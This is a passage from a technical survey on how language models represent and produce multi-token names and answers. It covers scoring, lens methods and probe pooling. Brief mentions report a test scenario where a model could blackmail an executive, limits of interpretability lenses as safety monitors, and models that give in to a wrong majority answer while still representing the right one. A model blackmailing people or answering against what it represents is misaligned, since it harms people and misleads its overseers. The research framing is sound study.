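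The last-token state therefore contains information about both meaning and form, and comparing raw states mixes the two. This qualifies the term "erasure", since the state can still reflect a word's form even when a probe can no longer recover its exact tokens. But the analogies mostly involve single words, and the experiment doesn't test whether the filter could recover "Star" from the state at "Wars".

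### How a vector can identify a name without spelling it

These results fit together if identifying an entity and spelling its name are separate tasks. Suppose a text mentions Mandelbrot, which Pythia's tokenizer splits into "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t". The state at "t" may encode which mathematician the text is about, and later layers can use that information. When the model writes the name again, its token induction heads can copy "Mand" from the first position, "el" from the second, and so on. The hidden states at those positions are still available, so the state at "t" doesn't need to store the four tokens.

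If the original text is missing, the model has to produce the spelling from its weights, which works for frequent names but often fails for rare ones. This matches the reconstruction results. It also explains why providing the original sentence raises accuracy so much, and why Kaplan and colleagues found words that the model never repeated from a single state. The model may have recognized a word even when it fails to reproduce it.

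No experiment has yet tested the whole explanation in one model. A direct test would disable a model's token induction heads and give it names that it can reconstruct only with the original sentence. If the model copies these names token by token, it should fail on them but still write frequent names correctly. It might also replace some rare names with related ones, as Phi-2 did when it wrote "Changsha" for "Wenchang". Pythia-6.9b is the only model in both Morand and colleagues' reconstruction tests and the dual-route experiments. However, its two routes are the least distinct, so Llama-3-8b or OLMo-2-7b would be a better choice.

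## How multi-token answers are formed and read

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, so "New York" takes at least two steps. Researchers often score only the first token, because a single run over the prompt gives probabilities only for the next token. This is enough for one-token answers, but scoring only the first token of a longer answer can reverse the result of an experiment.

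### Scoring a complete answer

For a prompt $x$ and an answer $A$ with the tokens $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, the full probability is the product

$$P(A \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(a_j \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{j-1})$$

The probability of an answer's first token is only an upper limit on the probability of the whole answer. Suppose a model has to name the city where someone was born. It gives "New" a probability of 0.6, and after "New" it gives "York" a probability of 0.3, so the probability of "New York" is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. It gives the single token "Boston" a probability of 0.25. A score based on first tokens wrongly ranks "New York" above "Boston", because the 0.6 also covers "New Orleans", "New Haven" and every other continuation of "New".

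In one experiment in *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) checked whether an intervention made the first token of a particular answer the model's top prediction. They dropped every item where any two of the three answers involved began with the same token. This is a reasonable way to handle shared first tokens when the candidate answers are known in advance, but it doesn't rule out that the predicted token was the start of some fourth answer.

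The full product gives the probability that the text begins with "New York", which includes texts that continue as "New York City". To score "New York" as a finished answer, a researcher has to multiply it by the probability that the answer stops there, for example with a period.

Exact match avoids these calculations by letting the model generate the answer, but the generated answer may not be the one with the highest full probability. Under greedy decoding, the model always writes its most probable next token. In the example it starts with "New", so it can't produce "Boston", even though "Boston" is more probable than "New York". To allow for different wordings, Ni and Zou let their models generate 12 tokens and accepted an answer if the text began with any known alias of the right entity.

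### Length normalization

Each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so long answers tend to get low scores. A common correction divides the log probability by a power of the length. Gong and colleagues use this formula as a baseline for ranking phrases:

$$S(A \mid x) = \frac{1}{n^{\alpha}} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(a_j \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{j-1})$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is the log of the full probability. With $\alpha = 1$, their setting, it is the average log probability per token. The average for "New York", converted back from logs, is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.3} \approx 0.42$, so the order changes again.

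| Score | New York | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| First token only | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Full probability | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Per-token average ($\alpha = 1$) | 0.42 | 0.25 |

Normalization favors names whose later tokens are easy to predict. If the first token of a three-token name has a probability of 0.1 and the other two are then certain, the name's full probability is 0.1, but its normalized score is about 0.46, well above Boston's. If the same name were a single token with a probability of 0.1, both measures would be 0.1. The normalized score can be useful for comparing how natural phrases of different lengths are in a context, but it doesn't show which answer the model is most likely to give.

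Earlier work also had to score answers of several tokens in masked models, which fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. In *Do PLMs Know and Understand Ontological Knowledge?*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether BERT and RoBERTa could name the class of an entity, such as "Sports Team". They put one blank in the prompt for each token of a candidate and scored the candidate by the mean, the highest or the first of the tokens' log probabilities. They also tried a single blank for all the tokens. None of these scores is the probability of the phrase, since the model fills the blanks in parallel and its prediction for "Team" doesn't depend on "Sports" being there. Taking the highest value also lets one predictable word give a good score to every candidate that contains it.

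### How much of the answer exists before its first token

If a model's hidden state already encodes "York" when the model is about to write "New", measuring only the first token misses that information. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Future Lens*, using the 28-layer model GPT-J. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". They replaced the last hidden state of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", with the hidden state at "in". If the model then writes "New York City", the state must have carried information about more than the next token.

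The most successful version replaced the unrelated prompt with ten trained vectors, fitted separately for each layer. It predicted later tokens with just over 48% accuracy and did best in the middle layers. A baseline that used only counts of token pairs reached 20.1%. A linear map from the same hidden states did worse than the trained prompt, especially after longer tokens. Pal and colleagues suggest that information about how to finish a long word may be hard to read directly but accessible through the model's own weights. This fits the reconstruction experiments with the Entity Lens, where the hidden state seemed to identify a name and the weights seemed to supply its spelling.

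In the test that gave the 48% figure, the model received "New" as input along with the transplanted state when it had to produce "York", so the test measures what the state adds to the first token. The test included only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy also depended strongly on how predictable the text was. It was 26% where the model gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% where that probability was above 90%.

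A probe can also read a later token from a model's hidden states when that token plays no part in what the model writes first. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, where a probe could predict many future tokens although the model doesn't need to plan. They count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that the word fits into (backward planning). *What's the plan?* (2026) uses nearly the same pair of conditions. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies a similar distinction to token positions in rhyming couplets. A probe may predict the coming rhyme especially well from one position, but that position is a causal site only if replacing its hidden state with one from another poem redirects the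 rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. All the models did well when the correct article was "a", which is more common. Only the 14-billion-parameter model was also reliable when it was "an", with a recall above 0.8. The two smallest models always chose "a".

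The researchers used transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate an MLP with features that are mostly inactive and so easier to interpret. In the 14-billion-parameter model, they found features for "accountant" that were already active at "is". Setting such features to zero made the model worse at predicting "an" but barely affected its predictions of "a". Multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed greatly improved its results on "an", including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The effects were much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so that the "accountant" features could only affect the output directly. Their influence therefore runs partly through other features, such as ones that promote "an".

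One objection, particularly important for multi-token answers, is that the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word, so that "an" is simply its first token and involves no planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models show the same pattern in "there is 1 dog left", where "is" depends on the number, but "is" and "1" are hardly a single word. This reply is fair but leaves open what happens with real names. A model may write "New" because its hidden state already represents New York, or because "New" begins many plausible cities at once. Swapping one city's representation for another's before the model writes the first token, and checking the whole generated name, could distinguish these two cases.

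The evidence for planning is weaker over longer distances. Hanna and Ameisen also gave Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often had the rhyme available in advance, but they rarely used it to shape the words before it. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found this backward planning, and *What's the plan?* reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using its own measures. A name is much shorter than a line of verse, so the results for "an accountant" are probably a better guide to how models produce names.

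### The Jacobian lens

To see an answer before the model writes it, a researcher needs a readout that works in the middle layers, where the logit lens is often unreliable. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced one at Anthropic, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It starts from a simple question. If the hidden state at one position changes slightly, how do the final-layer states at that position and all later ones change? The matrix that answers this for one pair of positions is a Jacobian. The lens averages it over positions and over a thousand ordinary text passages:

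$$J_\ell = \underset{x,\; i \le j}{\text{mean}} \; \frac{\partial h_j^L(x)}{\partial h_i^\ell(x)}$$

In this average, $x$ is a passage, $i$ is the position of the change, $j$ is the same or a later position, and $L$ is the final layer. The lens then multiplies a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and converts the result into scores for the vocabulary:

$$\text{lens}(h_i^\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_i^\ell)\right)$$

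$W_U$ is the model's output matrix and "norm" is its final normalization. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Because $J_\ell$ is a Jacobian averaged over many contexts, it reflects what the hidden state tends to make the model output, now or later, rather than how the model uses a concept in a single prompt.

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. At the colon before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the component of the hidden states along the "Soccer" direction with an equal one along the "Rugby" direction, the model named rugby instead. So for this one-word answer, the lens found a direction that affects the model's answer.

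The method gives one such direction per vocabulary token because the output matrix $W_U$ has one row per token, and each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the direction for one token. "Black hole" has no row in $W_U$, so it has no direction. A researcher can't easily add one by differentiating the probability of the whole phrase, because the probability of "hole" after "black" depends on the model having received "black" as input, which requires sampling that token first.

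The lens shows a multi-token phrase in pieces. Gurnee and colleagues report that "prompt injection", a type of attack on language models, appears as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to connect. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an executive, the top entries were "black" and "ext". When a question required the model to think of photosynthesis, the closest entry was "phot".

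They name this among the lens's main limitations. It may explain why some interventions failed, since the model's representation of a concept need not match the direction of any single token. It also makes the lens less useful as a safety monitor, because a plan may not show up clearly if its key concept has no single-token name. Even a lens with entries for phrases would give only a list, in which "spider", "legs" and "eight" could all appear without any indication of how they relate.

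### Late layers turn words back into tokens

Even if a model represents "photosynthesis" as a unit, it still has to write the word one token at a time, starting with "phot". The 2022 work on single neurons that introduced the term "detokenization" also described the opposite process, retokenization, in which neurons in the last layers convert a word or concept back into tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues found a clear case in translation, where they used the J-lens to interpret what activates each of three transcoder features and what each feature adds to the hidden state.

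| What activates the feature | What it promotes | French word |
|---|---|---|
| "Water" in several languages, plus common French words | "eau" and fragments that begin with "ea" | eau |
| "Love" in several languages, plus common French words | "am" | amour |
| "Game" in several languages, plus common French words | "j" | jeu |

The features for love and game each add only the start of the French word. The model can work out the rest later because, once it has written "am", it receives that token as input. This also suggests why the first token gives such a limited view of an answer, since the concept of love is present before the layer but only "am" is visible after it. The evidence comes from the features' weights, and the experiment didn't test whether translation fails when the features are removed. The features belong to a network that imitates the MLP, so they aren't single neurons.

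The switch to tokens appears to happen in the late layers. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the J-lens showed "orange" across a range of layers, but in the final layers it showed "edly", the rest of the word. A reading from the last few layers therefore mostly reflects the next token, and earlier layers are more useful for studying the whole answer.

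### Template lens and oracle lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose two extensions for words and phrases. The template lens covers a fixed list of about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, Claude wrote short passages that end just before the word would naturally appear, without using it. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the end of these passages to get $\mu_w$, and computed

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

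where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the hidden states over all the passages. The formula has the same form as the directions that Sadeghi and Becker compared for probing and steering. It finds the direction that best separates contexts where the model is about to say the word from other contexts. The length of the word in tokens plays no role, because the hidden states come from before its first token.

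On the blackmail and photosynthesis examples, the template lens showed the full words. In a test with 126 questions, each requiring an unstated concept of one to four tokens, the J-lens got much worse as the concepts became longer, and averaging its scores over a word's tokens didn't help. The template lens performed about equally well at all lengths. It also worked for interventions on names. When the model was asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven one changed its answer from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens directions for "tch" and "beeth" did not produce this change.

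The template lens is correlational, though, and it sometimes shows the final answer in layers where the model should still be at an intermediate step. In the last layer, the word the model wrote next was among the top ten templates only 67% of the time. Some words ranked high on many texts where they made no sense and had to be removed from the list. Each new word also requires a few hundred runs of the model.

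The oracle lens removes the fixed list by training two more models. The first learns to turn any phrase into a template vector. The second learns, through reinforcement learning, to propose phrases whose vectors can be combined to approximate a given hidden state. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance on average, after rescaling. The lens produced "expose his affair and" on the blackmail scenario and "delete keys while iterating" on faulty code. These phrases are much more informative than "black", but the evidence for them is mostly selected examples.

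### Concept Lens

Gong and colleagues wanted to read out phrases without a fixed list or expensive training. Their method, Concept Lens, finds candidate phrases and then tests each one against the hidden state.

To find candidates, the method takes tokens from the top 100 entries of the J-lens and treats each as the possible start of a phrase. The model receives the original text and this first token, then completes the phrase, up to four tokens in total. From "black", for example, it may produce "black hole". The method keeps at most 25 candidates per layer.

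To get a vector for a candidate $C$, it inserts the phrase into a fixed prompt that tells the model to remember the concept and then continues with "The capital of France is Paris". The vector comes from the hidden states at tokens of this unrelated sentence:

$$v_C = \sum_{t} \alpha_t\,\left(h_t(C) - \mu_t\right)$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average hidden state at position $t$ over many concepts, and the weights $\alpha_t$ add up to one. Gong and colleagues set both using 300 one-token words, giving larger weights to positions where the result agrees with the J-lens directions. The candidate's score is how closely $v_C$ and the hidden state under study point in the same direction after both pass through the lens. Ordinary vocabulary tokens are scored on the same scale, so the candidate can be ranked against them.

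The vector is unusual in being a weighted mean over tokens that come after the phrase, rather than the phrase's first token, its last token or their mean. To test the method, Gong and colleagues split 500 one-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and tried to identify the original word's J-lens direction among all 500. The method found the right one in 98.0–99.8% of cases across five models, compared with 29.0–58.2% for the direction of the first piece alone and 23.4–66.8% for the mean of both pieces. As with the earlier experiments on artificial splits, this doesn't prove that the method works equally well for phrases that never had a token of their own.

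The main test used 2,400 questions, written by GPT-5.5, that require an unstated concept of two to four tokens. For example, one question asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, and the model should infer "black hole" before answering "event horizon". A readout succeeds if the concept is among the top ten entries at any layer in a broad middle range. Concept Lens can run on the J-lens or on the R-lens, a variant meant to be more faithful in early layers. The table gives the success rates in percent, first for the complete methods and then with the right concept added to the candidates.

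| Model | Template lens | Concept Lens (J) | Concept Lens (R) | Template lens, concept supplied | Concept Lens (J), concept supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.9 | 44.3 | 61.9 | 67.5 | 91.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 69.9 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 73.2 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 21.9 | 23.1 | 40.3 | 78.6 | 80.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.5 | 46.5 | 61.8 | 80.8 | 83.3 |

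Concept Lens averages 36.6% with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. Much of this advantage comes from vocabulary, since the template lens's list of 38,400 entries contained only 25.7% of the concepts in the test. When the right concept is available to both methods, the J-lens version leads by less than three points in the two largest models.

Missing candidates are also the main reason Concept Lens fails. With the J-lens, it proposed the right concept for only 30.1–56.4% of the questions, depending on the model. In Qwen3.6-27B, asking the model for candidates without any clue from the lens worked better than taking them from the R-lens (61.7% against 43.0%).

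Direct guessing may succeed because the model reads the question when it proposes candidates and can work out the answer from the text, whatever the hidden state contains. Gong and colleagues tested this by keeping the candidates and their vectors fixed and replacing the hidden state with one from a paired question about a different concept. The share of cases in which the right concept ranked among the top ten candidates fell from 61.0–88.2% to 1.0–10.9%. So the candidate list depends heavily on the text, but the ranking does depend on the hidden state.

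A further test used 37 pairs of concepts that share a first token, so a first-token score can't tell them apart. Concept Lens got both concepts right in 19 to 26 of the pairs, depending on the model, so even the best model failed on about three pairs in ten. In the three smaller models, averaging the directions of all the tokens in each phrase did worse, succeeding on 7 to 18 pairs.

The comparison with answer probabilities is closer. When Gong and colleagues ranked phrases by normalized log probability, the right concept reached the top ten in 70.6–88.1% of the cases where the model had proposed it, compared with 85.1–98.3% for Concept Lens with the R-lens. But Concept Lens had an advantage because it could use its best layer for each question, while the probability gives only one score. In Qwen3-14B, the probability ranked the right concept first more often than Concept Lens did (32.7%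 against 20.1%).

Interventions give some evidence that the vectors affect the model's output. Gong and colleagues removed one concept's vector from the hidden states and added the paired concept's vector. In the J-lens version, the new concept's answer entered the top ten next tokens and the original answer dropped out in 15.7–59.0% of trials. This happened in 1.4–9.8% of trials with template vectors and almost never with random ones. These results contrast with the successful Tchaikovsky swap in Claude, which may be due to differences in the models, the templates or the strength of the intervention.

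The method is also sensitive to wording. On a subset of the questions, rephrased in three ways, the success rate ranged from 0.3% to 4.2% in Qwen3-14B and from 43.0% to 56.3% in Gemma-3-12B. A comparison with a public version of the oracle lens was inconclusive because the two methods shared only one layer of Qwen3.6-27B, just before the layers where concepts become readable. At that layer, the oracle lens's output mentioned the right concept in 2.2% of cases and gave its exact name in 0.4%, while Concept Lens reached 1.1% with the J-lens and 2.8% with the R-lens. A model may not represent "black hole" at all when it answers such a question, so some of the misses may be correct.

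### Scoring an entity by the first tokens of its words

Researchers who only need to check for one known entity can use a simpler workaround. Ni and Zou studied whether a model that switches to a majority's wrong answer still represents the premise of its original answer. In one example, the model has to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, and several scripted participants insist on Rome. They asked whether Spain, which nobody mentions, could still be read from the model's hidden state when it gives its second answer.

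Some of the entities in the study, such as universities, have names of several words. Ni and Zou give an entity $E$ the best J-lens rank among the first tokens of its content words:

$$\text{rank}(E) = \min_{w \in \text{content}(E)} \text{rank}\left(\text{first token of } w\right)$$

Words like "University" and "Republic" don't count. An entity counts as represented if it ranks in the top 100. The final measure is the rate at which the entity is represented minus the rate for a control entity of the same kind that plays no part in the conversation. Among models that had given in, this difference was 0.85 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 in Qwen3.6-27B, 0.24 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.03 in Llama-3.1-8B. With the top 10 instead of the top 100, it fell to 0.12 in Qwen3.5-4B and to zero in the others. The premise is therefore detectable, but it usually ranks below the top 10.

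Taking the best rank makes false matches more likely for longer names. If any one unrelated token has a probability $p$ of reaching the top 100, a name with $m$ content words has a chance of roughly

$$1 - (1-p)^m$$

With $p = 0.03$, this is 3% for one word and about 9% for three words. A control entity corrects for it only if its name has about the same number of content words.

Other errors arise because a first token can fit more than one name. If a tokenizer splits "Salamanca" after "Sal", a model that represents Salzburg may produce the same match. Universities are a particular problem, because removing the generic words from a name like "University of Oxford" leaves only the city. A model that represents only the city would count as representing the university, and subtracting the score of a university elsewhere wouldn't remove the error. Ni and Zou delete tokens that two entities in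 the same item share, and drop an entity if no tokens remain. In the category that links people to universities and their cities, this drops 23% of the universities in the source data, because they share all their content words with the answer. The remaining matches are more reliable, but universities named after their cities are excluded.

They also built a direction for each entity by averaging the J-lens directions of the same first tokens. Adding the direction of the original premise brought back the original answer in up to 41% of trials in Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for a control entity. In Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, and in Gemma and Llama the premise had no more effect than the control. An average of first-token directions can therefore influence an answer in some models, even though it can't distinguish all names.

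### Reading correctness from the answer tokens

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024) tested whether probes can detect a wrong answer from a model's hidden states. In a response like "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, a city on the river", only the tokens of "Hartford" give the exact answer. Probes for correctness generally worked better at exact-answer tokens than at the end of the prompt or the response, although probes trained on one kind of task often didn't transfer to another.

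In an answer of several tokens, the hidden state at the last token can reflect the complete answer, while the state at the first token precedes the rest of it. If the right answer is "New York" and the model writes "New Orleans", the state at "New" can reflect the error only as an expectation about the next token. Reading either state requires someone to locate the answer in a response that already exists, whereas Ferrando and colleagues read the uncertainty feature before the response began.

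Before studying unstated premises, Ni and Zou tried to read a model's preferred answer to multiple-choice questions at the position where it states a letter. As a check, a coordinator told the model which letter to report regardless of its own choice. The readout, at a layer chosen in advance, did not rank the model's own letter first in any of 1,000 cases. This result doesn't contradict Orgad and colleagues, because Ni and Zou used a readout of the letters rather than a trained probe for correctness. A hidden state may contain a signal that the answer is wrong without containing the answer the model would otherwise have given.

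## Probes: first token, last token or mean

A probe predicts a property from one vector per name, so its accuracy depends partly on how the researcher derives that vector from the name's tokens. Morand and colleagues found that the mean over a name's tokens is better for reproducing the name, while the last token is better for predicting related entities. A short calculation shows when averaging should make a probe more accurate or less accurate.

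### What averaging does to a signal

Suppose a probe scores each hidden state for the attribute "is in France", and a name has three tokens. The attribute adds 3 to the score at the last token and nothing at the other two. The last-token vector scores 3, while the mean vector scores (0 + 0 + 3)/3 = 1.

The scores also contain noise, meaning everything else in the hidden states that changes the score. If the noise at each token is independent and has standard deviation $\sigma$, averaging $n$ tokens reduces it to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For an attribute of strength $s$ that is present only at the last token, the signal-to-noise ratios are

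$$\text{last token: } \frac{s}{\sigma} \qquad \text{mean: } \frac{s/n}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{s}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}$$

In the example, the ratio falls from $3/\sigma$ to about $1.7/\sigma$. Averaging reduces the noise, but it reduces the signal more.

If every token carries the attribute at full strength, the mean keeps the whole signal and its signal-to-noise ratio is $s\sqrt{n}/\sigma$, or about $5.2/\sigma$ in the example. If only $k$ of the $n$ tokens carry it, including the last, the ratio is $ks/(\sigma\sqrt{n})$, so the mean beats the last token only if $k$ is greater than $\sqrt{n}$. That requires at least two tokens in a three-token name and at least four in a nine-token name.

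Where the signal is depends on the attribute. Identifying an athlete's sport usually requires the full name, so in a causal model most of the signal should be at the end of the name. The language a name comes from may be recognizable at every token.

The noise is unlikely to be fully independent, because the tokens of a name share the same context. If the noise at any two tokens has correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the mean is

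$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

With three tokens and a noise correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, the noise in the mean has a standard deviation of $0.82\sigma$, compared with $0.58\sigma$ for independent noise. If every token carries the attribute, averaging then improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of only 1.2. If only the last token carries it, the mean has 41% of the last token's ratio, compared with 58% for independent noise.

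If one token in a name has an extreme value in its hidden state, that token can also dominate an equally weighted mean. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) found single values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest values in Llama-3-8B were around 30 to 40.

### Why a fixed threshold treats long names differently

A probe usually has one threshold for all names. In the example, 1.5 is a sensible choice for last-token vectors because it lies halfway between 0 and 3. If the noise is normally distributed with $\sigma = 1$, the probe accepts 93% of the names that have the attribute and 7% of those that don't, whatever their length. The same threshold gives very different results for the mean when only the last token carries the attribute:

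| Tokens in the name | Average score with the attribute | Accepted, with the attribute | Accepted, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 50% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 19% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 7% | 0.1% |

A researcher could wrongly conclude from these figures that the model has less information about entities with long names. A separate threshold for each length would remove this bias but not restore the lost signal. If half of the three-token names have the attribute, the best threshold is 0.5, which classifies 81% of them correctly, compared with 93% for the last token. If every token carried the attribute, the average score would stay at 3, and a threshold of 1.5 would classify longer names more accurately than shorter ones.

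Max pooling, which keeps the highest score at any token, avoids the dilution but has the opposite bias. Each extra token increases the chance that noise will push a score over the threshold, so the probe would wrongly accept 19% of three-token names and 24% of four-token names.

Results on longer texts are mixed. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested sentences for environmental, social and governance content. The last token worked best for the environmental task, and max pooling worked best for the other two. Sadeghi and Becker estimated a direction from averaged states and scored whole texts by their highest-scoring token, but this never worked better than using the last token.

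### Subword pooling in bidirectional models

Researchers faced the same choice earlier with BERT and similar models, in which every position can attend to the whole text. The original BERT paper used the first token of each word to recognize names. Later work on parsing reported that the choice made no difference.

Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, tested nine ways to combine a word's pieces in two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. They trained small neural networks on hidden states from layer 6 of 12 to predict grammatical features, parts of speech and named entities. One method, attention pooling, learns how much weight to give each piece. The table shows some of the mBERT scores, in percent.

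| Task | Language | First | Last | Mean | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case of nouns | Finnish | 33.0 | 90.7 | 88.1 | 93.9 |
| Gender of adjectives | Czech | 41.5 | 77.1 | 63.0 | 75.6 |
| Case of nouns | Arabic | 76.5 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| Form of verbs | English | 83.7 | 91.2 | 89.7 | 90.7 |
| Part of speech | English | 95.5 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Part of speech | Korean | 84.8 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 94.1 |
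| Named entities | English | 91.0 | 90.7 | 91.2 | 90.8 |
| Named entities | Korean | 92.8 | 92.1 | 93.3 | 92.8 |

The results for grammatical features fit the calculation above. Finnish and Czech mark case and gender at the end of a word, so the last piece carries most of the signal, and in Czech the mean scores 14 points lower. Attention pooling gave the last piece the highest weight for more than 80% of the words in the grammatical tests. The exception was Arabic case, where the first piece usually got the highest weight, possibly because modern Arabic often drops the case ending and the preceding word is a better clue.

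For named entities, the choice of method made little difference. The first piece beat the last in all nine languages and both models, but never by more than 0.7 points. One reason is that many words have only one piece, and most of the methods give the same vector for those words. mBERT splits only 14% of English words, compared with 67% of Finnish and 76% of Korean words. The experiment pooled pieces only within single words, so it doesn't show how to combine the words of a name like "Eiffel Tower".

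These results may not hold for models with a causal mask. In mBERT, the state at the first piece of a name can reflect the text after it. Llama's causal mask prevents this, so the first piece's small advantage for named entities in mBERT is no reason to use it in Llama. The mean also differs, because in a bidirectional model every state it averages can reflect the complete name, while in a causal model only the state at the last piece can.

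The last piece's advantage for word endings is more likely to carry over, since that piece contains the ending. The Finnish result is also a reason not to assume that a position stores everything it can access. The first piece could attend to the ending in every layer, yet the probe correctly predicted the case from the first piece only a third of the time. The gap between the first and last pieces was smaller in higher layers, so a comparison at a single layer can exaggerate or hide it.

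In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) grouped the vectors of common nouns into clusters and compared these with human categories such as furniture and birds. They tested eight prompt templates on three bidirectional and five causal models, and the mean over a word's tokens gave the most consistent scores. They chose the mean for this reason, but consistent scores aren't necessarily the highest. The words averaged only 1.65 to 2.35 tokens, depending on the tokenizer, which limits how much results can differ between the first token, last token and mean.

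### Telling entities apart

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* provides the closest comparison for names in causal models. It tests whether mentions of the same entity have similar vectors in GPT-2, two Llama-2 models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Matching mentions to entities is difficult when one name refers to several entities, as with "Oxford" for the city and the university, or when one entity has several names, as with the rugby team called both "Māori All Blacks" and "NZ Maori".

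The researchers used about 164,500 sentences that mention 7,877 entities. They reduced each mention's vector to 20 dimensions, averaged the vectors for each entity to get its center, and assigned every mention to the nearest center. An F1 score measures how well the resulting groups match the real entities. The figures below are areas under a curve of F1 against difficulty, not AUROC values, so 0.5 does not indicate chance performance.

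| Vectors | Ambiguous names | Entities with varied names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, last token, layer 0 | 0.381 | 0.290 |
| Llama-2-7B, last token, layer 8 | 0.868 | 0.817 |
| Llama-2-7B, last token, layer 32 | 0.877 | 0.635 |
| GPT-2, last token, best layer | 0.801 | 0.663 |
| FastText, mean of word vectors | 0.352 | 0.611 |

FastText gives each word the same vector in every sentence. It therefore can't separate the two meanings of "Oxford", but it can often match different names for the same team because they share words. On varied names, GPT-2's best layer and Llama-2-7B's last layer were only slightly better than FastText. If a probe identifies entities well at layer 8 but scores similarly on word vectors, the model's processing may contribute much less to the result than the layer 8 score suggests.

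Repeating the analysis with the mean over each name's tokens gave almost the same trends. The one clear difference was at layer 0 of Llama-2-7B, where the mean did better on varied names. The mean also did better when Morand and colleagues reconstructed names from the embedding layer. By the middle layers, using the mean seems to make little difference for this task.

But this comparison removes much of the mean's usual disadvantage, because the researchers gave the model each sentence twice, as in "Alice went to Paris. Alice went to Paris", and used the vectors from the second copy. Even the first token of a name in the second copy can attend to the full name in the first, so the early tokens in the average had access to information that they lack in ordinary text. To measure the effect of the causal mask, an experiment would have to compare the last token and the mean on both single and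 repeated sentences.

The repetition is useful for names whose meaning becomes clear only later in the sentence. It is less suitable for studying how a model normally processes a name, because the second mention is in an unusual context and the model may be copying from the first.

The random baseline also doesn't show how much of the separation comes from the entity labels. In 4,096 dimensions, random vectors scored 0.99, higher than Llama-2-7B's 0.93, partly because each mention helps determine its own entity's center. The researchers therefore used 20 dimensions, where random vectors scored only 0.01. But they generated these random vectors directly in 20 dimensions, while the model's vectors went through a projection that uses the labels. Putting random 4,096-dimensional vectors through the same projection would measure the labels' effect.

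In a separate test, the researchers patched a mention's last-token vector into a question about whether X refers to one entity or another, with the most similar other entity as the wrong option. With vectors from early layers, Llama-2-13B chose correctly in about 74% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, so the vectors contain usable information about the entity. But the model's accuracy on an entity correlated only weakly (0.18) with how well that entity's mentions separated from those of other entities, so clear clusters are a poor guide to whether the model will identify a given entity.

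### Averages over generated text

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, found a large advantage for averaging hidden states, but they averaged over text that the model wrote itself. They asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scene in an image caption and had it generate 128 tokens. They then measured whether captions with similar hidden states belong to images that an image model also represents as similar. The score is 1 if the two sets of similarities match perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

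| Final-layer states | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean over generated tokens | 0.411 |
| Max pooling over generated tokens | 0.351 |
| Best single generated token | 0.291 |
| Mean over prompt tokens | 0.184 |

Averaging across tokens beat even the best single position, which the researchers could identify only after scoring all of them. Averaging no longer helped when they paired captions with the wrong images, so smoother vectors alone don't explain the gain. Combining the averages from the beginning, middle and end of the text also worked better than using any one of them, which suggests that these parts contribute different information about the scene.

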